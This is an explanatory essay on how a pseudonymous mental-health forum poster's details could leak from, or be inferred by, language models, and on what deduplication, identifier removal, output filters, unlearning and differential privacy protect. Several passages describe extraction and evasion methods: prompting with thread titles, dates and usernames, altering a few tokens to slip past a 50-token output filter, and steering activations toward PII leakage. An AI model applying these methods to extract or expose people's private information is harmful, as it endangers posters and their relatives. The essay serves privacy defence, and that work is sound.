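Some models specialise in support posts, such as MentalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on posts from mental health subreddits. An audit of such a model would be much better evidence about Ruth's forum than anything from a clinic. Ronaghi and colleagues mention no such audit in their review of earlier work, but they were looking for tests of clinical models, so one may exist elsewhere.

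Lehman and colleagues' result is the closest guide to how MentalBERT would behave, since MentalBERT also fills in missing words, and it suggests that simple attacks would recover little. It is a poor guide to models that write whole replies, like the one Kim and colleagues trained on r/SuicideWatch. Those models need a test like Ronaghi and colleagues'. A team could divide a subreddit's users into two groups with similar numbers of posts and train a model on only one group's posts. They could then ask the model about people in both groups, starting with a town and a job, then adding a username, then the title and date of a thread. They would have to score what the outputs reveal about users' relatives as well as the users themselves.

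### From the clinic to the forum

Like the notes in a patient's record, Ruth's 40 posts over two years each add a little to the same story. A model that combines text from several notes might also combine the town from one of her posts with her sister's diagnosis from another. Every time she starts a thread, she explains again that she has a baby, that she is not sleeping and that her sister is bipolar. She uses new words each time, so the model is less likely to reproduce her wording than text that a doctor pasted from the last visit, but it still gets several chances to learn the facts.

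The posts lack the real name and date of birth that head a medical note. A colleague of the sister's who knows only Ruth's job, family and approximate age is in much the same position as Ronaghi and colleagues' least informed attacker, who did little better than guess. He may also know her town, which that attacker did not, and a dental nurse is easier to single out in a small town than in all of America. Still, the best evidence that a casual question about Ruth would fail is that giving the model a patient's name as well as the basic facts hardly improved the attack, even though the patients' names were in the training data.

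Someone who has seen the forum could prompt the model more effectively by typing a thread's title, date and username in the order the page shows them, as Ronaghi and colleagues did with appointment details. He has no reason to do this while the thread is online, because he can read it. The attack becomes useful after Ruth deletes her posts, if he remembers the title or finds it in an old search result.

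Scale makes the greatest difference. The average patient supplied about 37,000 of the one billion tokens in Ronaghi and colleagues' training data, or one in 27,000. If Ruth's 40 posts average 300 tokens, they total 12,000, or one in nearly 500 million tokens in a training set the size of Olmo 3's, which has 5.9 trillion. Her posts would also usually appear only once, among text on every other subject, whereas the clinical model was trained on each note three times at the very end of its training. Memorization doesn't fall in exact proportion to these numbers, but a general-purpose model is unlikely to memorize Ruth's posts as well as the clinical model memorized its patients' notes.

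Li and colleagues tested models built by other teams and found that the kind of training text also affects how much a model copies. One model, trained partly on hospital notes, reproduced a 30-token run from them in 15.3% of tests, compared with 0.1% for its base model. Another, trained partly on 4.9 million medical journal articles, copied from the articles in only 0.25% of tests, compared with 0.18% for its base model. The articles are long, varied and mostly free of templates, and forum posts resemble them more than they resemble hospital notes in those respects. A model would therefore probably copy less from forum posts than from hospital notes. But forum posts contain little standard wording, so a larger share of what it copied would be about somebody's life.

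Comparing each medical model with the model it started from shows a large effect of medical training on memorization of hospital notes, but almost none for journal articles. This comparison is more reliable than the one Li and colleagues use to conclude that memorization is far more common in medicine than in general text, where they put it at about 0.1%. Their comparison exaggerates the difference because the 0.1% comes from Carlini and colleagues' early work on GPT-2, which was given no training text to continue, while the medical models were given the true opening of each record.

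These differences protect Ruth much less if a developer trains a model specifically on support posts. Suppose the company that hosts her forum builds a chatbot for new mothers from its own archive. The archive is small, so the developer trains the model on it several times. The posts include the usernames and dates the company stores with them, and members repeat their stories throughout. Another member who knows Ruth's username and roughly when she joined would then have something close to the appointment details that exposed a third of the patients with bipolar disorder.

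## Does a pseudonym protect the person who posted?

Suppose a chatbot gives a stranger one of Ruth's paragraphs word for word. In it, a dental nurse with a new baby is afraid that she has her sister's bipolar disorder. The paragraph contains no name and the stranger has never met Ruth, but she could still be identified, because she gives her town, job and family circumstances under one username, and very few people share all of them. Many people who post online assume that such details are harmless without a name. One Reddit user whom Krsek and colleagues interviewed saw no risk in mentioning a fifteenth wedding anniversary, because "lots of people have been married for 15 years". That reasoning is fair for a single detail, but not for a combination like Ruth's.

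### How a few details narrow the field

Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, estimate how many people fit everything that a post discloses. If *n* people could have written it, and *p* is the probability that one of them has all the disclosed characteristics, the expected number who fit is

*k* = *np*

A large *k* makes the writer hard to identify because many people fit, while a *k* of 1 means that only the writer fits. The table below applies this to Ruth, using only illustrative numbers.

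| Detail | Assumed share | People who fit (*k*) | log₂ *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | – | 40,000 | 15.3 |
| Is a dental nurse | 1 in 1,000 residents | 40 | 5.3 |
| Has a baby | 1 in 10 dental nurses | 4 | 2.0 |
| Has a sister with bipolar disorder | 1 in 50 | Ruth, and probably nobody else | about 0 |

The last column gives the remaining uncertainty in bits, where each bit is one yes-or-no question that would halve the group. After the third row, Ruth is one of four women. The other three each have a 1 in 50 chance of having a sister with bipolar disorder, so the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%.

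Each share has to be a share of the people who are left, because personal characteristics are rarely independent. If one resident in 40 has a baby, applying that rate to the 40 dental nurses would leave only Ruth. The table assumes one in ten because most dental nurses are women and many are of childbearing age. Zheng and colleagues give the example of social anxiety, which affects about 10% of people overall but 50% of people on the autism spectrum. Using the overall rate for an autistic writer would make the post look five times as revealing as it is.

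Zheng and colleagues studied 220 Reddit posts and chatbot conversations, some of them artificial. Each contained four disclosures on average, and the number of people who matched a given text's disclosures ranged from one to 56 million.

A person can be the only one who fits a description and still be hard to find. To identify the writer, a stranger would need a list of dental nurses that showed which ones had a baby and a sister with bipolar disorder, and no such list exists. Zheng and colleagues therefore say that a *k* of 1 exposes the writer to somebody who already knows a person matching the description, such as a close friend, but not to everyone on the internet.

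### Recognition by people who know her

An acquaintance has far fewer people to choose from. Suppose a colleague of Ruth's sister knows 150 people, which is about 7.2 bits of uncertainty. In the table, learning that the writer is a dental nurse removes 10 bits, so her job alone could be enough for him to identify her, even if she never named the town. He may also know things that no database contains, such as which week she went back to work. Like the attackers who knew patients' appointment details, he would be relying largely on what he already knows.

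The Reddit users whom Krsek and colleagues interviewed worried that people they knew would recognise their posts. They wanted software to warn them about dates, quoted messages and descriptions of particular arguments, which anyone involved would recognise. One feared that an estranged relative would find a post and use the Reddit account to get in touch. Another had often seen people on r/AmItheAsshole add a note that the person they were writing about had found the post. Participants also pointed out that if someone asked how to help a spouse with an addiction, the spouse might recognise them.

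Those readers would find the post on Reddit. A chatbot is less likely to deliver it to someone who knows the writer. In the earlier example of repeated sampling, about 1,000 people received a passage of Ruth's. If those 1,000 were a random draw from 50 million adults, and 150 people would recognise her, the expected number of acquaintances among them would be

1,000 × 150 / 50,000,000 = 0.003

But people who ask a given question are more likely than a random person to know someone it describes. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a new mother with a bipolar sister could well be that sister.

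Ruth's sister has no pseudonym of her own. Anyone who identifies Ruth can usually identify her sister too, and then knows the diagnosis. Ruth can judge how much of her own anonymity to risk for good advice, but every detail she adds about herself also exposes her sister.

### What software can work out from posts

Unmasking someone used to take a stranger a lot of time, but *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could do part of the work. The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked models to infer eight facts about the users, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4 got 85.5% right with its first guess and 95.2% with three. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and the model infers that the writer lives in Melbourne,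 where drivers use that manoeuvre.

Staab and colleagues established the correct answers by reading the comments themselves, and scored only facts they were fairly sure of. The percentages therefore show how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader. They estimate that GPT-4 costs a hundredth as much as human readers and takes 1/240 of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models are probably better at inferring such facts.

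Conversations about distress also reveal a lot about the person seeking support. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) created 240 artificial conversations in which one model played a person seeking support and another played a chatbot. Each invented person had a profile of 21 characteristics taken from an American health survey, and the researchers instructed the model playing that person to keep personal information private by default. A model that saw only the conversation recovered 33% of the average profile with its first guesses, or 41% when allowed three guesses for each characteristic. In 45% of conversations, it recovered all six characteristics that the researchers considered most sensitive. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones.

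Some questions are easy to get right in three guesses. The survey's distress scale, for example, has only three levels, so three different guesses must include the right one. The artificial people also revealed about as many characteristics as people in real counselling sessions (9.03 on average, against 9.11), but not the same ones. The level of depression came up in 86% of the artificial conversations and 27% of the real ones, while sex came up in 25% and 86%, and age in 47% and 88%. Wang and colleagues therefore probably overestimate how much people reveal about their mental health and underestimate how much they reveal about who they are, which matters more for narrowing a population. Ruth's posts contain many details of both kinds.

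### From a profile to a name

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, February 2026) tests the remaining step, from knowing these details about someone to knowing her name. It reports recall, the share of findable people whom a system identifies correctly, and precision, the share of the system's answers that are right. A system that answers only when it is confident has higher precision but lower recall.

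Their first test used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked their accounts to their profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. The researchers summarized what the members had written and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the summaries. An AI agent with web search then named 226 of the 338 members correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

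In one of the larger tests, the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a fixed pool of about 89,000 from Hacker News. It found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles at 99% precision. An older method, adapted from one researchers used to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings, did so for 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues also split Reddit users' histories in two and used the system to match the halves. This approximates someone abandoning one account and opening another. With a year's gap between the halves and 10,000 candidates, the system matched about a third at 99% precision. When it had only opinions about films, it matched 2.8%. Recall rose sharply with the amount of shared material. At 90% precision, it was 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. A throwaway account with a single post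 is therefore much safer than an account like Ruth's, with 40 posts.

None of these people closely resembles Ruth. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn is not trying to hide, and two halves of one account have more in common than a support forum account and a work profile. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say their recall figures may be too high. They chose not to test the system on Reddit or Hacker News users who were really anonymous.

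In the fixed-pool results above, everyone also had a match to find. Many members of a support community may have no public profile that fits their posts, and the system might then name somebody else. Lermen and colleagues calculate the effect on precision as

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the share of people who have a match. Among those people, *T* is the share the system matches correctly and *W* is the share it matches to the wrong person. *F* is the share of people without a match for whom it names someone anyway. Suppose *T* is 45%, *W* is 0.5% and *F* is 1%. Precision is 99% if everyone has a match, 83% if one person in ten does, and 31% if one in a hundred does. An attacker can restore precision by accepting only the most confident answers, but will then find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match,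 their method would find about 9% of the people with matches at 90% precision.

Results also vary with what people write about. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether anonymous chatbot conversations could be linked to the same users' earlier ones. The method linked at least one conversation for roughly 50–75% of people using AI for coding, but for at most about 10% of general chatbot users. It also wrongly found a match for 10% of people who were not in the records. Support posts are probably worded more like general chat, but they contain far more facts about the writer's life.

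A stranger would have difficulty finding information to match against the details in Ruth's posts. Her dental practice's website may confirm her town and job, which leaves 40 people in the illustrative table. A public birth announcement would reduce that to four. Her sister's diagnosis would identify her, but only to someone who already knew about it.

### Remembering a post and reading it

In most of these tests, the researchers gave the model the text. Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorized the Reddit comments and found nothing beyond a few common web addresses and quotations. Leaving Ruth's posts out of training stops a model from memorizing them, but it can still analyse them if someone pastes them in or if it finds them by searching the web.

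In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested how often models could identify people with and without web search. They wrote 822 artificial interviews about using AI at work, each based on public facts about a real person who had posted on r/IAmA, a subreddit where people introduce themselves and answer questions. With web search, the five best setups named 47–48% of the people. Without it, three models named 15–28%. After they masked names in the interviews, at least one model could still identify 85.3% of a sample of people whom models had identified before.

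The interviews were new, so the models could not have memorized them and must have identified the people from other pages in their training data. Memorization can therefore help a model identify the person behind a text it has never seen. Excluding support communities would not prevent this, because the pages that identified Ruth would be elsewhere. However, everyone in this test had a public presence on the web, and there is much less for a model to memorize about a private person.

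The models also misidentified people. When a search had returned the right person but the model still chose someone else, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. An error like this could attribute Ruth's account of her worst week to another dental nurse in her town.

These results support an objection to leaving the posts out of training. In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) classified 1,322 research papers on AI and privacy. Nearly half (48.4%) were about leaks of training data, while less than 8% were about inference, leaks through AI agents and the gathering of scattered facts. They think the risk that a model will repeat text verbatim from its main training is overrated, especially for text that appears fewer than four times, but they take memorization in later, specialised training seriously. On this view, a developer who drops Ruth's forum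 from the training data but sells a chatbot that can search the forum has dealt with the smaller risk. The developer has also given up whatever the posts could have taught the model about answering people in distress.

| | The model remembers the post | The model reads the post |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Training on the post, and a prompt that brings it back | The text, which a user supplies or a search finds |
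| How well it works on a private person | Usually badly, if the post appeared once | Better, if she has written a lot and has a public profile to match |
| After Ruth deletes the post | It can continue for as long as anyone uses the model | It fails unless someone kept a copy |
| Who might learn something | Anyone whose question brings the text back | Mostly people investigating her |
| Whether exclusion prevents it | Yes, if the developer also removes copies | No |

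A model's memory of Ruth's thread matters most after she deletes the thread and a search finds nothing. Archives weaken this reply to the objection, because a determined investigator may find the old posts in a Reddit dump and give them to a model. Ruth's husband or a colleague probably wouldn't know where to look, though.

People can also come across memorized text, or learn who wrote a post, without trying to. Mireshghallah and Li's classification lists an "innocent user" among those who may see leaked training data, but only a "malicious user" for inference and the gathering of scattered facts. However, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that AI agents sometimes linked anonymous records to real people during harmless tasks, though more often when asked to. A researcher who asks an agent to summarise Ruth's forum might learn who she is without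 wanting to.

Lermen and colleagues suspect that the models they used had trained on Reddit and Hacker News. The models did better when they spent longer reasoning, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the results, but it may have helped. If it did, excluding a forum from training would make its members somewhat harder to identify, even when a model can read their posts.

Exclusion therefore protects Ruth mainly when the disclosure would be accidental or when she has already deleted her posts. It does little to stop someone who is investigating her now.

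## What deduplication, removal of identifiers and output filters protect

A developer who keeps Ruth's forum in the training data can still reduce what the model reveals. Before training, the developer can delete repeated text (deduplication) and remove names and other identifiers. After training, the developer can edit the model or add a filter that blocks some of its answers. Developers routinely deduplicate anyway, because repeated text wastes computing time and can make models worse.

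### Deleting repeated text

Ruth wrote each post once, but the raw data may contain many copies. Common Crawl revisits pages, so an open thread can appear in dozens of its snapshots, and mirror sites and archives add more copies. For the open model *K2-V2* (2025), the developers dropped about 17% of their documents as exact duplicates, which left 40.21 billion. They then looked for near-duplicates across 99 Common Crawl snapshots and kept one document from each group.

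*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes two widely used deduplication methods. The first finds long passages that match exactly. A program joins the whole dataset into one sequence and sorts every position by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Passages that start the same way end up next to each other, so the program only has to compare neighbours. Where two documents share a run of at least 50 tokens, it deletes the run from one of them.

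The second method compares whole documents. It breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five tokens and calculates what share of all the sequences in a pair appear in both:

*s* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Doing this for every pair would take far too long, so a technique called MinHash estimates *s* from a short signature of each document. With Lee and colleagues' settings, it picks out a pair as a possible match with probability

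1 − (1 − *s*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that two pages are flagged as a possible match is 99.5% when their similarity, *s*, is 0.8, 30% when it is 0.7, and 0.04% when it is 0.5. A stricter comparison then checks the possible matches. The method is therefore very good at finding nearly identical pages but almost always misses pages that share half their text. If another member quotes a 300-token post of Ruth's and adds 300 tokens of her own, *s* is about 0.5, and document matching would almost certainly miss the pair. Exact matching would find the quotation.

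| Repeated text | Exact matching of 50 tokens | Matching of whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| A mirror site copies the thread | Finds it | Usually finds it |
| The crawler collects the thread with five replies, then again with fifty | Finds the shared posts | Probably misses it |
| A member quotes Ruth in a long reply | Finds the quotation | Misses it |
| Ruth has a 30-token signature under 40 posts | Usually misses it | Misses it, unless the posts are very short |
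| Ruth retells her story in new words | Misses it | Misses it |

The signature is a worrying gap because it repeats more often than anything else Ruth writes. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend minimizing repeated personal information in training data, but a developer who relied on the 50-token rule would leave a signature like this one in the data.

Lee and colleagues tested document matching and exact matching on C4, a cleaned part of Common Crawl. Its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations still occurred 61,036 times. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original C4 and similar models on deduplicated versions. When the first model generated text without a prompt, 1.9% of its tokens were in runs of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. Document matching cut this to 0.19% and exact matching to 0.14%.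 Neither method made the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, took a million samples each from the original model and one trained after they had used exact matching to remove duplicates from the data. The original model produced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data, and the model trained on deduplicated data produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. In other models, they found that a passage occurring ten times in the training data was generated roughly 1,000 times as often as one occurring once.

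If the rate at which a model reproduces a post grows with the cube of the number of copies in its training data, as that figure suggests, five extra copies of Ruth's post would make the model produce it 6³ = 216 times as often. The increase may be much smaller for personal details. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, found that names and similar details leaked only in proportion to how often they occurred, which would mean a sixfold increase. They trained existing models further on smaller collections, so the two results may not conflict. In either case, deleting the extra copies reduces Ruth's risk to that of a single post.

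Deduplication still leaves one copy of a post in the training data. The twentyfold reduction came from text that had been repeated, so a post that only ever appeared once gets hardly any of that benefit. Kandpal and colleagues found that models very rarely reproduced such passages anyway, but the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) cites several studies in which models memorized text with little or no duplication. Lee and colleagues say deduplication is not enough for material like medical records, which they think developers should never use for training.

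Developers may also repeat texts after removing duplicates. *K2-V2* describes the most important benefit of removing near-duplicates as control over how often the model trains on each text, and the Olmo 3 team repeated its highest-rated pages up to seven times. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled the copying. If that rate held, seven passes would produce about 22 times as much copying as one. Even if a developer says the data is free of duplicates, the model may have trained on Ruth's post several times.

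### Near-copies and retold stories

Deduplication works less well on the most heavily repeated text. Carlini and colleagues tested models trained by Lee and colleagues and found that deduplication reduced memorization of passages with up to about 100 copies in the original data, but not of passages with more. They suspect that methods fast enough for huge datasets inevitably miss some near-copies.

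Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much near-copies contribute to memorization. They added artificial 100-token passages, along with altered versions of each, to the training data of four small models. They then used membership inference to work out how many exact copies would have had the same effect. A version with ten tokens changed counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, so two such versions contributed more than one exact copy. A version with half its tokens changed still counted for 0.13 to 0.19.

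Shilov and colleagues also searched SlimPajama, a training dataset of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. Passages with 1,000 exact copies had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits. The 50-token rule would remove many of these, but about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of each passage would survive. The researchers scanned 5% of the dataset and scaled up the results. They chose passages with many copies and don't expect a random passage to have many near-copies.

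Much of this text comes from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French villages and towns that differ only in the name and a few facts. The finding therefore matters little for Ruth's account of her worst week. It matters more for crisis notices that moderators adapt from one forum to another, and for her signature. If she updates her baby's age in it every month, each version is a near-copy of the last.

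When Ruth retells her story, she changes far more than a few tokens. Shilov and colleagues had three language models paraphrase the artificial passages, and each paraphrase contributed only 0.13 to 0.34 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Paraphrases that shared more wording with the original contributed more. This suggests that small models mainly memorize particular words, and that ten retellings would do little to help a model reproduce any one of Ruth's sentences.

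But the risk to her sister comes from the fact itself, however it is worded, so repeated meaning may matter more than repeated wording. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) examined programs that did the same job as a training example without copying its text. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the Python examples in this group had on average 83 near-duplicates in meaning in the training data, compared with 14 for the baseline group. These examples averaged fewer than one near-duplicate in wording. Code is very different from support posts, but the result suggests that text matching can miss content repeated in different words.

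A retelling may also act more like an exact copy when the model is larger. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, calculated how training on a given document would change a model's parameters. In weaker models, the changes from an English page and its translation were often no more similar in direction than the changes from two unrelated pages. In more capable models they were increasingly similar, so the translation acted more like a second copy. They didn't test what the models could later reveal, but ten mentions of the sister's diagnosis might act as repetition in a large model even if no two share a phrase.

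Some developers now also remove texts that are close in meaning. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and dropped texts whose similarity to another reached a threshold of 0.92. Together with exact matching, this removed 11.6% of the tokens. It probably wouldn't help Ruth's sister, because most of Ruth's posts are about something else, such as sleep or going back to work, and mention the diagnosis in passing. A threshold low enough to group Ruth's posts together would first group her post about sleep with other women's posts about sleep, and delete theirs.

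### Taking out names and places

The simplest software for removing identifiers, like Dolma's filter, looks for fixed formats. Names and places have no fixed format, so developers use taggers, models trained to label such words from context. Lukas and colleagues cite results on clinical text in which a tagger found 97% of names and 80% of care unit numbers.

If a tagger finds 97% of names and its errors are independent, it has only a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of finding every instance of a name that appears 20 times in someone's posts. Real errors tend to repeat, however. A tagger that doesn't recognise "Bean" as a baby's nickname, for example, may miss it in every post.

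Lukas and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, once with the original text and once after two taggers had removed 21 kinds of identifying detail. They attacked each model by generating text from an empty prompt, and recovered 23% of the details from the model trained on the original cases but almost none from the one trained on the cleaned cases. However, they also relied on taggers to decide what counted as a leak, so a name the taggers overlooked could stay in the training text and come out of the model without affecting the result.

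The model trained on the cleaned text also memorized text around the removed identifiers. Membership inference on single sentences scored 0.82 for this model and 0.96 for the one trained on the original text, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Removing identifiers also raised perplexity from 9 to 16, making the model considerably worse at predicting this kind of writing.

Publishing the cleaned text can create another risk if the developer trains a model on the original. Lukas and colleagues gave an attacker the sentences with the identifiers masked and a list of 100 possible answers for each gap. Using a model trained on the original text, the attacker chose correctly 70% of the time for the court cases and 28% of the time for online reviews of healthcare providers. With a model trained on the cleaned court cases, the attacker chose correctly 1% of the time, the same as guessing.

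A support post shows what even a perfect tagger leaves. Suppose Ruth writes:

> Poppy is nine weeks old today. I'm due back at the dental surgery in Aldermouth in March and I can't face the patients. My sister Jo found out she was bipolar at 24, after her second baby, and she'd just started lithium when Dad had his stroke. Last night I stood on the landing for an hour because I was scared to carry Poppy downstairs.

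With names, places, dates and ages removed, it becomes:

> NAME is AGE today. I'm due back at the dental surgery in PLACE in DATE and I can't face the patients. My sister NAME found out she was bipolar at AGE, after her second baby, and she'd just started lithium when Dad had his stroke. Last night I stood on the landing for an hour because I was scared to carry NAME downstairs.

This gives Ruth substantial protection from strangers. With the illustrative shares used earlier, about 100 of 50 million adults would fit the description once the town is removed. It protects her much less from someone who knows the family. A colleague who remembers Jo taking time off when her father had a stroke can recognise her without any names, and so learn about the lithium.

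*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, 2025) tested how much an attacker can recover from text that has been cleaned to protect privacy. Microsoft's commercial tool for removing identifiers failed to protect 74% of the information in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, many of which describe a patient's case. Everyday details such as someone's social routine could also reveal their age or a history of drug use. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that tools said to offer control over how much sensitive information they remove give only superficial protection, because what is sensitive depends on context.

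A developer could delete more details, including the job, the lithium and the stroke. But Ruth is asking whether what happened to her sister is happening to her, and without those details a reader can't tell what she is afraid of. A model trained on the post would learn little about how to answer her.

On a pseudonymous forum, removing usernames, thread titles and posting dates may be more useful than removing names. An attacker could use these details to prompt a model, as Ronaghi and colleagues did with appointment details, and they also link Ruth's 40 posts to one another. A model can learn how people talk about postnatal depression almost as well without them.

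### Blocking answers

An output filter can check each answer before the user sees it. The simplest kind blocks any long run of text that matches the training data. It has the same weakness as exact deduplication. In an earlier experiment, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, found that changing four evenly spaced tokens in a 100-token passage got it past a 50-token rule. A filter with that rule could therefore pass a copy of Ruth's paragraph with 96% of its tokens intact.

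This can happen without anyone trying to evade the filter, because models often alter their training text slightly when they reproduce it. A filter could allow for small differences, but it would then block more harmless text, since many people write that they "haven't slept properly in weeks". Even a loose comparison of wording would not catch a model that states Jo's diagnosis in a new sentence.

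An output filter can also reveal what a model was trained on. If it blocks only text from the training data, someone could enter half of a post they had saved and, if the service cut off the continuation, learn that the model had trained on it. A developer can make this harder by blocking some other answers too, but then other users lose those answers.

Another kind of filter uses a second model to judge whether an answer reveals something private about a real person. This could catch a paraphrase, but the second model often couldn't tell whom the answer describes. A sentence about a dental nurse with a bipolar sister might be about Ruth, about an invented person, or about the user's own family. Blocking all such sentences would make the chatbot useless to the many people who want to talk about a relative's illness. Even on the narrower task of deciding whether a note revealed a diagnosis,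 GPT-5 produced many false positives in Ronaghi and colleagues' study.

Output filters leave the model unchanged, so anyone who can download it can run it without them. Further training may also undo a model's training to refuse certain requests. The blog post *Large Language Models Memorise Their Training Data*, which attacks AI companies' claims about copyright, reports a study in which further training made some leading models reproduce much more text from copyrighted books than earlier tests had. The same method might recover much less from a forum post, because books circulate in many copies.

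### Editing a model after training

Unlearning is the attempt to make a finished model behave as if it had never trained on certain text. Retraining without the text would do this reliably but is far too expensive to repeat for every removal request, so researchers have looked for ways to change only the parameters responsible for a leak.

Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, attacked three open models to find memorized email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses. For every leak, they estimated how much each layer contributed and adjusted each layer in proportion to its contribution, so that a prompt that had produced a real email address now produced a dummy such as mail@domain.com. The method reduced leaks in a number of setups, in some cases to zero, and the models kept their general language ability.

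An email address suits this treatment because it has one correct form and an obvious harmless replacement, but Jo's diagnosis has neither. If the developer replaced "bipolar" with another illness, the model would make a false statement about a real woman. If the edit blocked one sentence, the model might still reveal her diagnosis in answer to a different question. Ruzzetti and colleagues checked whether the exact detail still came out, so their results don't show whether such an edit would protect her.

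The developer also has to find the leak before fixing it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that failing to extract a text is no evidence that the model never trained on it. If the developer searches the model for Ruth's posts and finds none, it has nothing to edit, even if the model has memorized them. Ruth could help by sending the developer a list of her posts, but that would reveal to the company which pseudonym is hers.

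In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) found patterns in a model's internal activity that, when strengthened, make the model more likely to produce personal details whatever the prompt. They found these patterns without seeing the training data, and strengthening them drew out substantially more personal details than existing prompt-based attacks. They suggest that a developer could use the same patterns to reduce leaks. Anyone with a copy of an open model could also use them to increase leaks, and because the method targets identifiers, it may not protect a story like Jo's.

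### The posts that stay

Deleting some people's text can change the risk to others. Lee and colleagues warn that a program that removes repeated passages may remove only the credit for a piece of writing, so a model learns the content without its source. On Ruth's forum, the program might find the same paragraph in her post and in a reply that quotes it, and delete it from her post. The paragraph would then remain under another member's username, even if Ruth later asked the developer to delete everything from her account.

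Removing some posts might also make the remaining ones easier to memorize. A model mostly predicts a post from patterns it has learned from similar posts, and it memorizes details that those patterns don't explain. If 50 members describe a sister with bipolar disorder and 45 of them opt out, the model has only five accounts from which to learn how people talk about this. Each account is then harder to predict, so the model is more likely to memorize its details. Something similar could happen if a developer deleted the posts that leaked most and retrained the model, because posts that had been fairly ordinary would become the most unusual ones left.

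Kandpal and colleagues' results are weak evidence that deduplication can raise the risk for some passages. Their best membership test scored 0.87 on text from the deduplicated model and 0.88 on text from the original, although the deduplicated model reproduced far less of its training data. They suggest that the few passages it still reproduced may have been distinctive in some way. But the two models reproduced different passages, so the comparison can't show that deduplication raised the risk for any of them.

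A developer who honours opt-outs should therefore repeat the leak tests on the retrained model and cover members who stayed. Someone who saw no reason to opt out when 50 people had told the same story might decide differently if she knew only five were left.

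## What differential privacy guarantees to someone who posted

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a trained model, whatever the record contains and whatever an attacker tries. Deduplication, name removal and output filters stop only the kinds of leak their designers looked for. The limit under differential privacy doesn't depend on the rest of the data, so Ruth would keep the same guarantee if 45 of the 50 members with stories like hers opted out. How much this protects her depends on how strict the limit is and on what the developer counts as one record.

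### The definition

Imagine two training datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that only one of them contains a certain record. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different models. In the standard definition, which Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use, a training method *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set *S* of possible results,

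Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The same must hold with *D* and *D*′ swapped. This means adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most exp(ε), apart from a small allowance, δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, the largest possible factor is e², or about 7.4. Suppose a model trained without one of Ruth's posts has a one-in-a-million chance of naming her town in answer to a certain question. Adding the post to the training data can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million. The limit applies to the model's answers as well as its parameters, because no computation on a private model can weaken the guarantee.

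The definition also limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that the post was or wasn't in the training data. With an ε of 2, testing the model can raise the odds that it was to at most 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. The attacker would still have real doubt, but the test can still be informative.

Differential privacy does not prevent a model from inferring what it could infer without the record, such as through a lucky guess about a sister's diagnosis. Brown and colleagues describe the protection as equal to what a person would get by withholding her data.

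### How private training works

The usual training method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, set out the algorithm, which repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random batch of about *B* examples from the training data.
2. For each example, compute the gradient **g**, a list of numbers showing how to change every parameter so that the model predicts that example better.
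3. Clip the gradient. If its length is greater than a fixed limit *C*, shrink it to *C* by multiplying it by *C*/‖**g**‖.
4. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise with a standard deviation of σ*C*/*B*, where σ sets the noise level.
5. Adjust the model's parameters using the noisy average.

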